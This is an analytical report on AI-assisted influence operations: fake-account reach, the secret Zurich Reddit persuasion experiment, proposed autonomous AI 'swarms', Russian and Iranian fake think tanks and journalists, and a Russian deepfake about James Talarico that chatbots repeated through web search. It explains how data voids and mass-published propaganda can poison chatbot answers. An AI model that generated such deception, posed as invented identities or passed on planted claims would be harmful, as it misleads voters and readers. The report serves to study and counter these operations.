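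Both cases fit the idea that a post reaches few people without an established account. They are not a controlled comparison with Fish Food, because the topics, writers and intended readers were all different. OpenAI is also an interested party, since it needs data centers and was itself a target. Data Center Bandwagon only partly counts as disinformation, because the worry about electricity prices is real, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the deception was mostly about who was speaking.

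More staff would not necessarily have helped. The February report describes a Chinese law enforcement program with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, according to documents that one user asked ChatGPT to edit. One of its targets was Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. OpenAI found videos from the campaign against her on YouTube, and the most popular had four views. The best-performing meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. Investigators probably missed some of the activity, because platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

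### Larger samples

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a study by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, covers far more accounts. It used machine learning to identify fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and found between 5,000 and 11,000 active ones on each side. The typical account got one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts.

Each year, though, an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 reactions per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. Some of the reactions came from other fake accounts, but many were real. These few accounts also wrote much of what the others repeated. In 2026, 72 percent of their posts were original, compared with 10 percent for fake accounts as a whole.

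This repeats the Fish Food pattern across thousands of accounts instead of six. It is still a correlation, and content could explain part of the gap because the large accounts post more original material. Even the large accounts get modest results, with 20 reactions to a post that could reach 20,000 followers, or one per thousand.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against follower counts as the explanation. It covers 82,076 misleading posts of all kinds to which X users had attached a Community Note, a correction that appears publicly once raters with different views find it helpful. According to the notes, 6,024 of the posts contained AI-generated material. These posts came from small, new accounts more often than the other misleading posts did, but they were more likely to go viral.

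That doesn't fit a simple rule that big accounts get the views. But 87 percent of the AI-generated posts included an image or video, and they were more often entertainment, so they have little in common with Rybar's political comments. The sample is also skewed, because hardly anyone writes a correction for a post with 57 views. Small accounts mostly enter the sample after one of their posts has already spread widely, and the thousands of posts that few people saw are missing.

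Follower counts also seem to matter less where recommendations fill most of the feed, as with the fake doctors on Instagram.

An operator with no followers can also reply to other people's posts. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports 123,000 replies and 4.7 million views for a network of pro-Trump bots on X. If the bots wrote those replies, each got about 38 views on average, fewer than the least-viewed Fish Food tweet. The network's total was still about 30 times the views of the most-viewed one.

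Operators can also reach people through paid ads. In a romance scam from the February report, the operators bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men with a taste for golf, yachts and fine dining. The ads led to a flirtatious chatbot, and OpenAI names them as a key reason that people engaged. Judging by their messages, the scammers may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, although OpenAI could not verify this.

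### The experiment on Reddit users

A team from the University of Zurich reached readers without followers or ads. From November 2024 to March 2025, it ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Someone who asks for counterarguments will probably read the replies, so an unknown account has as good a chance of being read as any other.

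The team described the experiment in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). The team's accounts commented on 1,061 posts without revealing that a model had written the comments. Each post was randomly assigned one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. For personalized replies, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had previously written on Reddit. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had already earned deltas, so that it would write like the community.

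| Version | Comments that earned a delta (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18 | 13 to 25 |
| Generic | 17 | 12 to 23 |
| Community style | 9 | 5 to 14 |
| Human comments (baseline) | 3 | 2 to 3 |

The draft's main claim is that the AI accounts were three to six times as persuasive as people. The personalized replies would have ranked in the 99th percentile of regular commenters, and in the 98th percentile of the commenters with the most deltas.

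Tailoring, however, made almost no difference; the personalized replies did only one point better than the generic ones. With about 160 posts per version (assuming an even split), the true gap could be anything from 7 points worse to 10 points better. The third version, which imitated the community's style, seems to have done worse, but it also used a different model, so style may not be the reason. These results agree with the survey experiments, where tailoring a good argument to the reader made it little more persuasive.

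The comparison with people is weaker than the comparison between versions, because only the versions were randomized. The human baseline includes every hasty remark in the forum, while a model chose each AI reply from several drafts. The ranking against experienced commenters partly addresses this difference. The team also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post, dropping those posts made the accounts look more persuasive than they were.

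The accounts also used invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, these included a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement, a trauma counselor and a sexual assault survivor. A chatbot posing as a survivor can claim personal experience, which an honest chatbot can't. Some of the effect may therefore come from the fake identities rather than the arguments, and the draft does not separate the two.

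The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments in total and received 137 deltas. That is a lower rate than in the table, probably because the total includes deleted posts and follow-up replies. It is also a rather small result for four months' work. A successful tweet reaches a thousand times as many people, though it surely changes a far smaller share of their minds. The accounts were also posting to people who had asked strangers to change their minds, and few places on the internet are full of such people.

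The draft states that Zurich's ethics committee had approved the study, that a researcher checked every comment for harmful content, and that the team would inform the forum afterward. Its scientific reason for the secrecy is that most persuasion studies pay people who know they are being observed, so nobody can tell how well the results carry over to ordinary life.

The forum's moderators told their users, "We think this was wrong," and rejected the experiment's novelty as an excuse, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Nobody had asked the posters for permission to include them in the study or to have a model guess their ethnicity and politics from their old comments. The researchers, who had left their names off the draft, scrapped the study after the backlash. 404 Media reports that Reddit made "formal legal demands" against them.

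The moderators have the stronger argument, because a promise to tell people later is not consent. But the episode also shows why so little field evidence exists. Researchers who want to measure what an influence operation could achieve must either deceive people, which a real operation can do without ethics approval, or settle for a less realistic study.

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that no user said during the experiment that they suspected an AI was writing the comments. The accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, so they built up some standing of their own.

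### Could AI agents build the audience themselves?

The Fish Food comparison takes each account's followers, or lack of them, as given. Schroeder and colleagues argue in a 2026 *Science* article that AI agents could soon do the work of gaining followers.

They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue a common goal in different voices, adapt to reactions in real time, work across platforms and need little supervision. Such agents could map who follows whom, find potentially receptive communities, and join them with posts that suit local beliefs and slang. They could like one another's posts to make a view appear popular. They could also test many versions of a message, keep the ones that get a response, and continue for months. If this worked, an operation could build a following without having one at the start.

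Based on the Fish Food figures, an operator would need about 2,600 accounts like the smallest one to match the large account's 150,000 views. Each would need some 800 followers, with little overlap between accounts. The texts would cost a few dollars, but winning two million followers would be hard, and agents would have to make that easier.

Agents would still have to compete for people's attention with celebrities, friends and one another. Even if an agent attracts 800 followers with recipes and school gossip, they may leave or not care once it starts posting that the tap water is unsafe.

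Learning from reactions also requires an audience. Suppose that 1 percent of viewers react to a message and a better version would raise this to 1.2 percent. To tell the two apart reliably, an operator would need roughly 43,000 views of each version, or about 750 posts per version at 57 views per post. A single account posting once a day would need four years to run this test. A swarm of 1,500 accounts could do it in a day, so scale helps, but only if the accounts already have a few hundred followers. The same number of accounts like those around Tech and Tariffs would collect almost no data.

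Schroeder and colleagues argue that the cost and pace of human work held back operations like the Internet Research Agency's. The Chinese program also fits poorly with that argument, because it had hundreds of employees and still got four views on YouTube. They could fairly reply that hundreds of people pasting memes are a poor guide to agents that hold real conversations. The Reddit results support them on that point, but the Reddit accounts posted in a forum that already had readers.

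The *Science* article also warns that if AI-written posts flood people's feeds, users and ranking algorithms may rely on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame to decide what deserves attention. New accounts would then find it harder to get noticed, whether an agent or a person runs them. Swarms could therefore raise the value of an account that already has 600,000 followers. The authors call their claims about harm conditional and expect the outcome to depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts.

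Field evidence for such swarms is thin. In mid-2023, Filippo Menczer and colleagues found more than a thousand bots on Twitter that posted AI-generated text to promote crypto scams. Menczer, a co-author of Stuff's *Swarms of AI bots can sway people* (2026), writes there that they could identify the bots because the programmers had carelessly let through messages in which ChatGPT refused a request. The search would have missed bots whose operators filtered out those messages.

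By April 2026, the *New York Times* had counted at least 304 AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Although the influencers are AI-generated, a person may well be choosing what each account posts.

*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites research in which AI agents reproduced the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control. This makes automated campaigns technically plausible, but it doesn't show that such agents could win over real followers.

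Two Six Technologies found no flood of new accounts on X between 2024 and 2026. Output from the fake accounts fell by half, and operators repurposed old accounts instead of creating new ones. They seem to use AI mainly for pictures and translation. Pro-Russian accounts now post in a median of six languages, up from two. The analysts conclude that operators are not widely using AI agents to create accounts, either because they lack the skills or because X's defenses work.

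Their method would miss a good swarm because it covers only accounts that at least sometimes post openly pro-Chinese or pro-Russian (or anti-Ukrainian) content. It leaves out deep-cover accounts that discuss only another country's politics, and it would also leave out an agent that spends a year posing as a friendly neighbor in a residents' group.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, from October 2026, describes four levels of AI use in disinformation. At the first, people use models to write and translate. At the second, they direct a set of distinct fake personas. At the third, agents adjust a campaign on their own, and at the fourth, which is the most speculative, agents also revise its intermediate goals. Fish Food belongs at the first level. The Reddit accounts were barely above it, because a researcher approved every comment.

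The same paper, which shares its lead author with the *Science* article, predicts that operations combining language models and people will come before fully autonomous swarms. The models would supply volume, translation and variations on a message, while people would contribute local knowledge, judgment, credibility and access to accounts. Activists, influencers or commentators abroad could choose from the AI-written drafts and post them under their own names, so there would be no fake accounts for their followers to detect.

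## News outlets: false experts, fake journalists and imitation news sites

An influence operation with no followers can reach a newspaper's readers by getting its content published there. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a research center in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented seven journalists. OpenAI also reviewed the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts.

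### A research center with unwitting staff

OpenAI named the Russian operation "Dark Clark". It seems to have aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of its activity concerned domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its front was the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region and relations with India. The operators used the fake identity "Mia Clark" to hire local researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The evidence suggests that the researchers did not know they were working for Russians.

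OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the center and believes its staff wrote most of them as original research. Genuine research on the Indian diaspora does not harm Ukraine, so the operators probably valued it as cover. It gave them local employees, contacts with experts, and a publication record that would look credible in a quick search. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling this the "most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted.

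The operators mostly used ChatGPT for office work, especially reports to an unidentified superior. They less often had it produce propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the resulting claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But people ran the center, and OpenAI compared it to a 2020 Russian operation that had posed as an independent news outlet before ChatGPT existed.

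The operation's greatest success began with an email, if what the operators told their superiors is true. They said that in May 2026 they had written to schools in Lima from an address that imitated the regional education authority's. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one such event. After a Polish news report about the event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for people who profess support for Bandera.

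### Does Dark Clark belong in Category Five?

Because of that reaction, OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, which rates operations by how far their content spreads beyond their own accounts. No operation OpenAI had previously disrupted had reached that level.

The rating is defensible but generous. Nimmo's example of a Category Five amplifier was the leader of the British opposition, a much more prominent figure than one of 720 members of the European Parliament. The rating also describes a single moment and does not measure how many people read the research center's 60 articles.

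One could also argue for Category Six, since at least one school apparently held an event, which is a real-world effect. However, the operators would have achieved it by giving orders in an authority's name, not by spreading content that anyone believed. The politician's suggestion was not a policy response unless a government acted on it.

Anyone can look up the press reports and the politician's reaction, but the evidence that a fake email caused the event is weaker. It comes from the operators' reports to their superiors, and OpenAI warns that these also took credit for things the operators had nothing to do with. If the operators had only read about the school event and then claimed it, they would not be responsible for the Category Five moment. OpenAI evidently believes they were responsible, because it calls the episode a "Russian fake".

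According to Lautman, the operators also took credit for a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Investigators had already linked both to Politology, a network with roots in the organization of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also backed the Internet Research Agency. So either Dark Clark was part of Politology, or its staff were claiming credit for someone else's work. OpenAI could not establish whether the same organization was behind both Dark Clark and Politology.

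### Seven journalists who did not exist

ChatGPT played a larger part in the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines". According to Mina's *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (2026), the operators had it revise long English articles, adapt them to a particular outlet's requirements, and write the emails that offered them to editors. It also wrote the professional biography of one of the seven invented authors. The operators approved the revisions and maintained social media profiles for several of the authors, but real editors decided whether to publish the articles.

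OpenAI found almost 100 articles from July 2025 to October 2026, and they appeared more often after war broke out between the United States and Iran in early 2026. Many criticized the war's effects on Americans. Mina points out that such criticism may be legitimate, and that the deception was about who was making it. Under this report's definition, the articles are disinformation mainly because of their bylines.

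OpenAI wrote of "roughly a dozen" outlets, while the *Washington Post* reported at least 20, in an article that InternetUA translated into Ukrainian. The British site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 of the articles, about a fifth of the total, under four of the names.

The same operators also generated batches of English and Persian comments about the war. The comments and articles came from one team using one model on much the same subject, which allows a useful comparison of the two delivery channels. The comments got few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI put them in Category Two. It put the articles in Category Four, and one of the outlets that carried the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers.

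Some placements deserve less weight than others. One of the fake authors, "Ervin B. Hoskins", posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without prior review. Posting there is more like opening a social media account than convincing an editor. Middle East Monitor chose what it published, but it describes itself as supporting the Palestinian cause, and many of its readers probably already opposed the war.

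The clearest breakout, and the smallest, came in September 2026, when the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly in a Florida county of about 15,000 people, ran a Hoskins column on the costs of the war. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, had received the column from PeaceVoice, a small liberal organization in Oregon that had been sending the paper material for years. Adlerstein told the *Washington Post* that he usually passes over PeaceVoice's columns because the area is so conservative. This one struck him as thoughtful rather than as a sharp attack on President Trump, which would have been a problem for most of his readers. Because he knew PeaceVoice, he saw no need to check who Hoskins was.

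### What an editor's acceptance adds

The operators tailored these articles to editors more than to readers. That is easier than guessing what will appeal to someone of a certain age or party, as the models had to do in the survey experiments. Outlets publish their submission rules, so an operator knows what length, tone and subjects an editor wants. The operator also has to persuade only one person, who then publishes the article for all the outlet's readers.

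When an editor accepts an article, the outlet's readers see it, and many of them assume that somebody has checked it. Acceptance can therefore increase both the article's reach and its effect on each reader, whereas a large social media account mostly increases reach. If an unknown account posted that a town's new treatment process had poisoned the tap water, most residents would call it a rumor. If the regional paper ran the same text as a column by an invented hydrologist, residents who already had doubts would have a published article to show their neighbors.

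Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, made a similar point in 2024. LAist quoted him as saying that operators who can generate content will still struggle if they can't put it before people "in a way that seems credible".

Each published article also makes the next one easier to place. An editor who looked up "Michael Harrison", another byline the Iranian operation used, might have found earlier articles, a biography, and profiles on Medium, X and Facebook that seemed to confirm one another. Some outlets promoted the articles on their own social media accounts too, which gave the operators a second audience for free.

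Nobody has measured how much these false experts, fake journalists and imitation news sites changed readers' minds. We can reasonably infer from how people treat newspapers that appearing in a news outlet makes a claim more credible, but opinion columns may persuade few readers no matter who wrote them.

AI's contribution is easier to see here than in Dark Clark. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranians language that "looked and felt and read authentic", which they would have struggled to produce a few years ago. That seems right for people who write in Persian and are trying to get past an English-speaking editor. The need for fluent English was a real barrier to publishing in news outlets, whereas a comment on X requires very little fluency.

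### Articles in the press and hardly any followers

Two operations described in OpenAI's February 2026 report show the same gap between social media and the press. The first, "No Bell", probably originated in Russia and produced articles about African politics that praised Russia and criticized Ukraine and the West. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to annoy President Trump's team. The operation's Facebook pages posed as news outlets in countries such as Kenya and Ghana. One page had about 3,000 followers, and three new ones had almost none.

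Its articles did better, and many appeared on African news sites under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a researcher with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The author photo matched that of a law student in St. Petersburg on a Russian networking site for lawyers. A news site in Ghana published one of the articles with a sentence that the operator had garbled while editing, so the site's staff can't have read it very closely.

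The second, "Trolling Stone", defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom the Argentine police had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Its users worked from several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and at least some were working for hire. Their Facebook pages, which also imitated news outlets, had a few hundred followers each, and a typical post got fewer than ten reactions. Yet regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of their articles. One article supposedly refuted a critical report in the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*. The operation's accounts then linked to that article in comments under the magazine's posts about music. The comments would have been less convincing without a published article to link to.

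OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose website rated countries on a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. The users OpenAI banned were in Russia and mainly used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site. The website's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site attributed one, on migration policy, to an Australian professor of food science.

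The institute's list of experts included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Fortune (2026) found that the site also listed two scholars who had died before the institute existed, and a living one who learned of the listing only when Fortune called. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that at least three people connected with the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner of the institute. The institute rejected doubts about its legitimacy as a think tank in a statement not signed by any named person.

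Typical posts still got few views, although some of the related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. The institute looked authoritative, but it had not reached the audience of an existing outlet. The operators may have been building it for later use. OpenAI was more concerned about what they had built than about the audience they had reached so far. Brandt reports that the operators also tried to plant fabricated papers on genuine academic platforms.

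| Operation | Audience on social media | In the press | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogus Bylines | Comments drew few views or replies | Almost 100 articles | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| No Bell | One page with 3,000 followers, others with almost none | 53 articles under the Godsin byline | Low Four |
| Trolling Stone | Pages with a few hundred followers | Some articles in regional outlets | Low Four |
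| International Burke Institute | Few views per post, Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | No confirmed placements | Low Three |
| Stop News | 172 followers on X, about 255,000 views on YouTube | "Partnerships" that were probably fictional | Two, originally Three |

The ratings in the table can't prove OpenAI's comparison of press placement with fake accounts, though they seem to support it strongly. An uncritical article in a mainstream outlet puts an operation in Category Four by definition, however few people read it. The YouTube channel of Stop News had 17 times as many views as there are people in the *Port St. Joe Star*'s county, yet the operation is rated two categories below Bogus Bylines. In Fish Food, a single tweet had over 150,000 views. A proper comparison would need the number of people who read each article, which the outlets could supply from their traffic data.

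The comparison also leaves out rejected pitches. Investigators can find published articles online, but a pitch that an editor deletes leaves no public trace. If the Iranian operators sent 200 pitches to place their 100 articles, editors accepted an alarming share, whereas 20,000 pitches would suggest that editors screened them fairly well. The finding that press placement reaches further is still plausible, because news outlets have readers and most fake accounts don't.

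### A rating that OpenAI had to lower

A mistaken belief about press placement can inflate an operation's rating, as happened with Stop News. This Russian operation, which resembled the work of a marketing company, ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. In October 2024 OpenAI put it in Category Three, largely because several British websites appeared to have agreed to "information partnerships" with it.

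VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later concluded that those partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had used technical flaws to add content to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) therefore downgraded the operation to Category Two.

The correction matters because a site is unlikely to promote a text or put it on the front page if nobody there knows about it. An article that the operator paid for can reach the outlet's regular readers, just as one accepted by an editor can. Operators could plausibly have paid in some of these cases. Lautman cites leaked documents showing that Politology paid local media to publish stories, and the Fish Food user's list of services included paid articles in French-language media.

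OpenAI could not confirm how Trolling Stone's articles got into the Argentine outlets, so the rating for Trolling Stone could turn out to be wrong in the same way. The rating for Bogus Bylines is better supported because Adlerstein has described how the *Star* came to accept the Hoskins column.

### An imitation news site before and after AI

An operator can run an entire fake news outlet instead of persuading an editor at a real one. That takes a lot of articles, since a site with only three stories looks suspicious. In *Generative propaganda*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues examined how a language model changed this work at DCWeekly, a Russian-backed site that posed as an American news outlet. The site mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them.

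After the site began using AI to help write its articles, it published more of them on a wider range of topics. In the team's survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

This result is consistent with models mainly making writing cheaper. The operators produced more text without losing quality, but the text had no greater effect on each reader. However, a before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes. The operators may have hired more people or received more money at about the same time, which would also have increased output.

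The extra articles help only if someone visits the site or if better-known people pick up its stories. They may help indirectly by making the site look like a normal newspaper, with a few planted stories among many ordinary ones. The Burke Institute also filled its website with little effort, by copying articles, but investigators could find the originals, which is harder when articles have been rewritten.

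### What outlets can check

Editors need to check whether a contributor exists, which would have been quick in several of these cases. Fact-checking the columns would not have stopped Bogus Bylines, because many of its arguments did not rely on false facts, and good English is no longer much evidence that a contributor is genuine.

A search of the Norwegian research database and the Bergen university library was enough to cast doubt on "Godsin's" doctorate. Hoskins claimed to be American, but Instagram's account information placed the account in Iran. Meta removed it in August 2026, the month before the Florida column appeared. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that the name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. For the Burke Institute, an email to almost any of its experts at their real university would probably have settled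 the matter.

Outlets that rely on an intermediary should ask what it has verified. The *Star* trusted PeaceVoice, which had trusted Hoskins. PeaceVoice has since tightened its ban on AI-generated submissions, but this only partly solves the problem. Someone in Tehran writing under a false identity could comply by writing the column by hand, while a real retired teacher in Ohio who used a chatbot to fix the grammar might violate the ban. A phone or video call would check the writer's identity more directly, although synthetic voices and faces are making calls less reliable.

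These checks take time, and a weekly with a tiny staff has little of it. Larger outlets can also be fooled. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", apparently another invented author, though nobody has established who was behind the name. Some real writers also need a pseudonym, for instance because they have family in Iran. An editor can protect them by learning who they are and not publishing their real names.

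Dark Clark would have passed most identity checks. The center's researchers were real people with real names who would have answered the phone and described their work honestly. An editor would have had to ask who paid them, and they could only have said "Mia Clark". The Burke Institute may also have had human representatives, since OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel submitted articles and attended conferences on its behalf. The useful check for reporters covering the school event in Lima would have been to call the education authority and ask whether it had sent the email.

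An outlet that discovers a fake author has to decide what to do with the articles. Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos told the *Washington Post* that they had removed the articles, although NPR had found the Daily Kos posts still online. Removal doesn't tell earlier readers they were deceived, so a correction under the original headline would probably serve them better. Daily Kos also has to deal with the effect on its community. Its founder, Markos Moulitsas, said members were already accusing people they disagreed with of being bots, and that an operation like this one "adds fuel to the fire".

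## Chatbots as a channel: the false video about James Talarico

In October 2026 a Russian fabrication about James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, appeared in answers from Google's and Microsoft's AI products within a day. Nobody had to get it past an editor, as an operator must to reach a newspaper's readers. Talarico had taught at a middle school in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013.

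### From the first post to the wrong answers

Texas opened early voting on October 19. At 10:10 the next morning, Texas time, an X account posted two videos in which a young man said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him in 2012. (The time comes from the post's ID number, which encodes when it was posted.) The account used the name of a real former pupil. Ravitch (2026), in *Politifact Rates Video Attacking Talarico as a Pedophile to be AI Fake*, reproduces a PolitiFact article reporting that the account was created in September and that its sign-up country was Romania.

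About 15 marketing bots shared the videos first, and larger political accounts followed, including one with more than 185,000 followers (Sellers, 2026, *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video*). The videos had more than 850,000 views within 24 hours, according to the security company Alethea (YAC News, 2026, *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil*). Jessica Brandt gives the figure as 850,000 people in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, but that is probably too high, because some views may be repeats or come from bots.

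On the morning of Wednesday, October 21, NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Brandt reports that three products repeated the false claim: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, and AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. The web pages that AI Overview cited did not mention the matter.

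The question was harder than it looks because someone had in fact accused Talarico, in a fake video. A chatbot could give the literally correct answer that he had been accused and still leave the user with a false impression.

The real former pupil told Lead Stories the same day that the video was "very much AI, very bad AI" and that Talarico had been a great teacher who never behaved improperly toward him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). A detection tool rated the two videos 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated. Lead Stories saved a copy of the original post at 11:54 that morning, so X seems to have left it up for almost 26 hours. PolitiFact found that the account had been suspended by October 22.

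YAC News reports that Graphika, a firm that tracks influence operations, attributed the videos on October 21 to the Russian operation Storm-1516 "with high confidence". One reason to believe this is that accounts sharing the new videos had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, as Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the Associated Press (MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026). Another is that the operation had used the same story in October 2024, when it accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president and also a former teacher, of abusing a pupil.

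According to Linvill, Storm-1516 had paid a West African actor for the 2024 attack. In 2026 it apparently used AI instead of an actor, which let it show the face of a man who had really been in Talarico's class. Using a real person made the story easier to believe, but also easier to disprove, since a reporter could phone him and ask.

After the post was removed, the Associated Press still found copies of the video on October 27, some with hundreds of shares. *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico. Tonight we’ll fund out if it worked* (Shalev, 2026) gives a later total of more than 1.3 million views. Google and Microsoft did not respond to NewsGuard's requests for comment, so outsiders have to infer how the claim got into the chatbots' answers.

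### How a web search turns into an answer

A false claim can enter a chatbot's answers through the text that developers trained the model on, or through a web search that the chatbot runs when someone asks a question. Brandt writes that several models "absorbed" the Talarico story, which sounds like training. But developers collect training text long before they release a model, and this story was less than a day old. It almost certainly came through search, which works roughly like this:

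1. A user asks whether anyone has accused Talarico of abuse.
2. The software determines whether the question needs current information. If so, it turns the question into search terms.
3. A search engine returns the pages that best match those terms.
4. The software copies passages from some of these pages into the text that the model works from.
5. The model writes an answer based on the passages, usually with links to some of the pages.

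The problem starts at the third step. A page matches the search if it contains Talarico's name and words such as "accused" and "abuse". A newspaper's long profile of him contains his name but not the accusation, while the fake account's post contained both. The post's text also named the school and the year, so a search engine could match it on many words even if it couldn't process the video.

At the fourth step, many of the signs that would warn a human reader can disappear. Someone scrolling through X might notice that the account was a month old. A model may get a sentence and a web address for each source, with an anonymous post and a newspaper article in the same format, and then describe both in the same tone.

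AI Overview's irrelevant citations suggest a fault at the fifth step. The model may have taken the claim from a passage that the software did not link to, or built its answer from the wording of the question. Google could check this in its logs.

A suspicious user would probably not have done much better by showing the chatbot the video itself. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

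### The hours in which nobody has checked

In the same tests, chatbots consistently disputed well-known election falsehoods, such as the claim that voting machines were rigged. Hundreds of articles rebut those falsehoods, so a search finds the rebuttals. On the morning of October 21, a search for the accusation against Talarico would have found little except the accusation itself.

That is a data void about one particular question, although the web holds a great deal about Talarico himself. At about 1 p.m. on October 21, almost 27 hours after the first post, Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for his name together with "former student" and "video" and found no matching report from an established outlet. The search used exact phrases, so it could have missed an article that worded things differently. NewsGuard's report, which was online by 1:45 p.m. at the latest, began to fill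 the void.

Every invented event starts in a data void, because journalists rarely debunk a story until enough people believe it. If the tap-water rumor blamed a chemical that doesn't exist, the only pages about that chemical would be the operator's.

Search engines have had this problem for years. Brandt points out that in the previous decade they returned Kremlin propaganda on topics with little authoritative coverage. But search users can at least see who published each link and notice that none comes from a newspaper. A chatbot combines the linked pages into a paragraph, and the user has to open the links to judge the sources.

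A chatbot can also face a void where a person would not. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) notes that many mainstream publishers block AI companies from copying their sites, for copyright reasons. State media and propaganda sites have no reason to block them. The language of the question also matters. In a NewsGuard audit, leading chatbots spread pro-China false claims 33 percent of the time in Mandarin and 24 percent of the time in English. NewsGuard attributes the difference to the dominance of Chinese state-sponsored content in Mandarin.

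### Planted for chatbots, or found by accident?

Researchers disagree about whether operators write for chatbots on purpose. The main suspect is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network mentioned in the first section. Daily Declaration (2025) cites an estimate that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year on some 150 domains in 46 languages, and Decode39 more recently put it at nearly 300 sites. Hardly anyone visits these sites, so the articles may be meant for programs to collect.

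NewsGuard tested this in early 2025 by putting 15 falsehoods from the network to ten chatbots. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. NewsGuard worded each question three ways, and one version imitated someone who wanted to spread the claim. That version is a fair test of how a model handles misuse, but including it probably overstates how often an ordinary user would see the falsehoods. NewsGuard also has a financial interest in the problem, because it sells data on false claims to AI companies.

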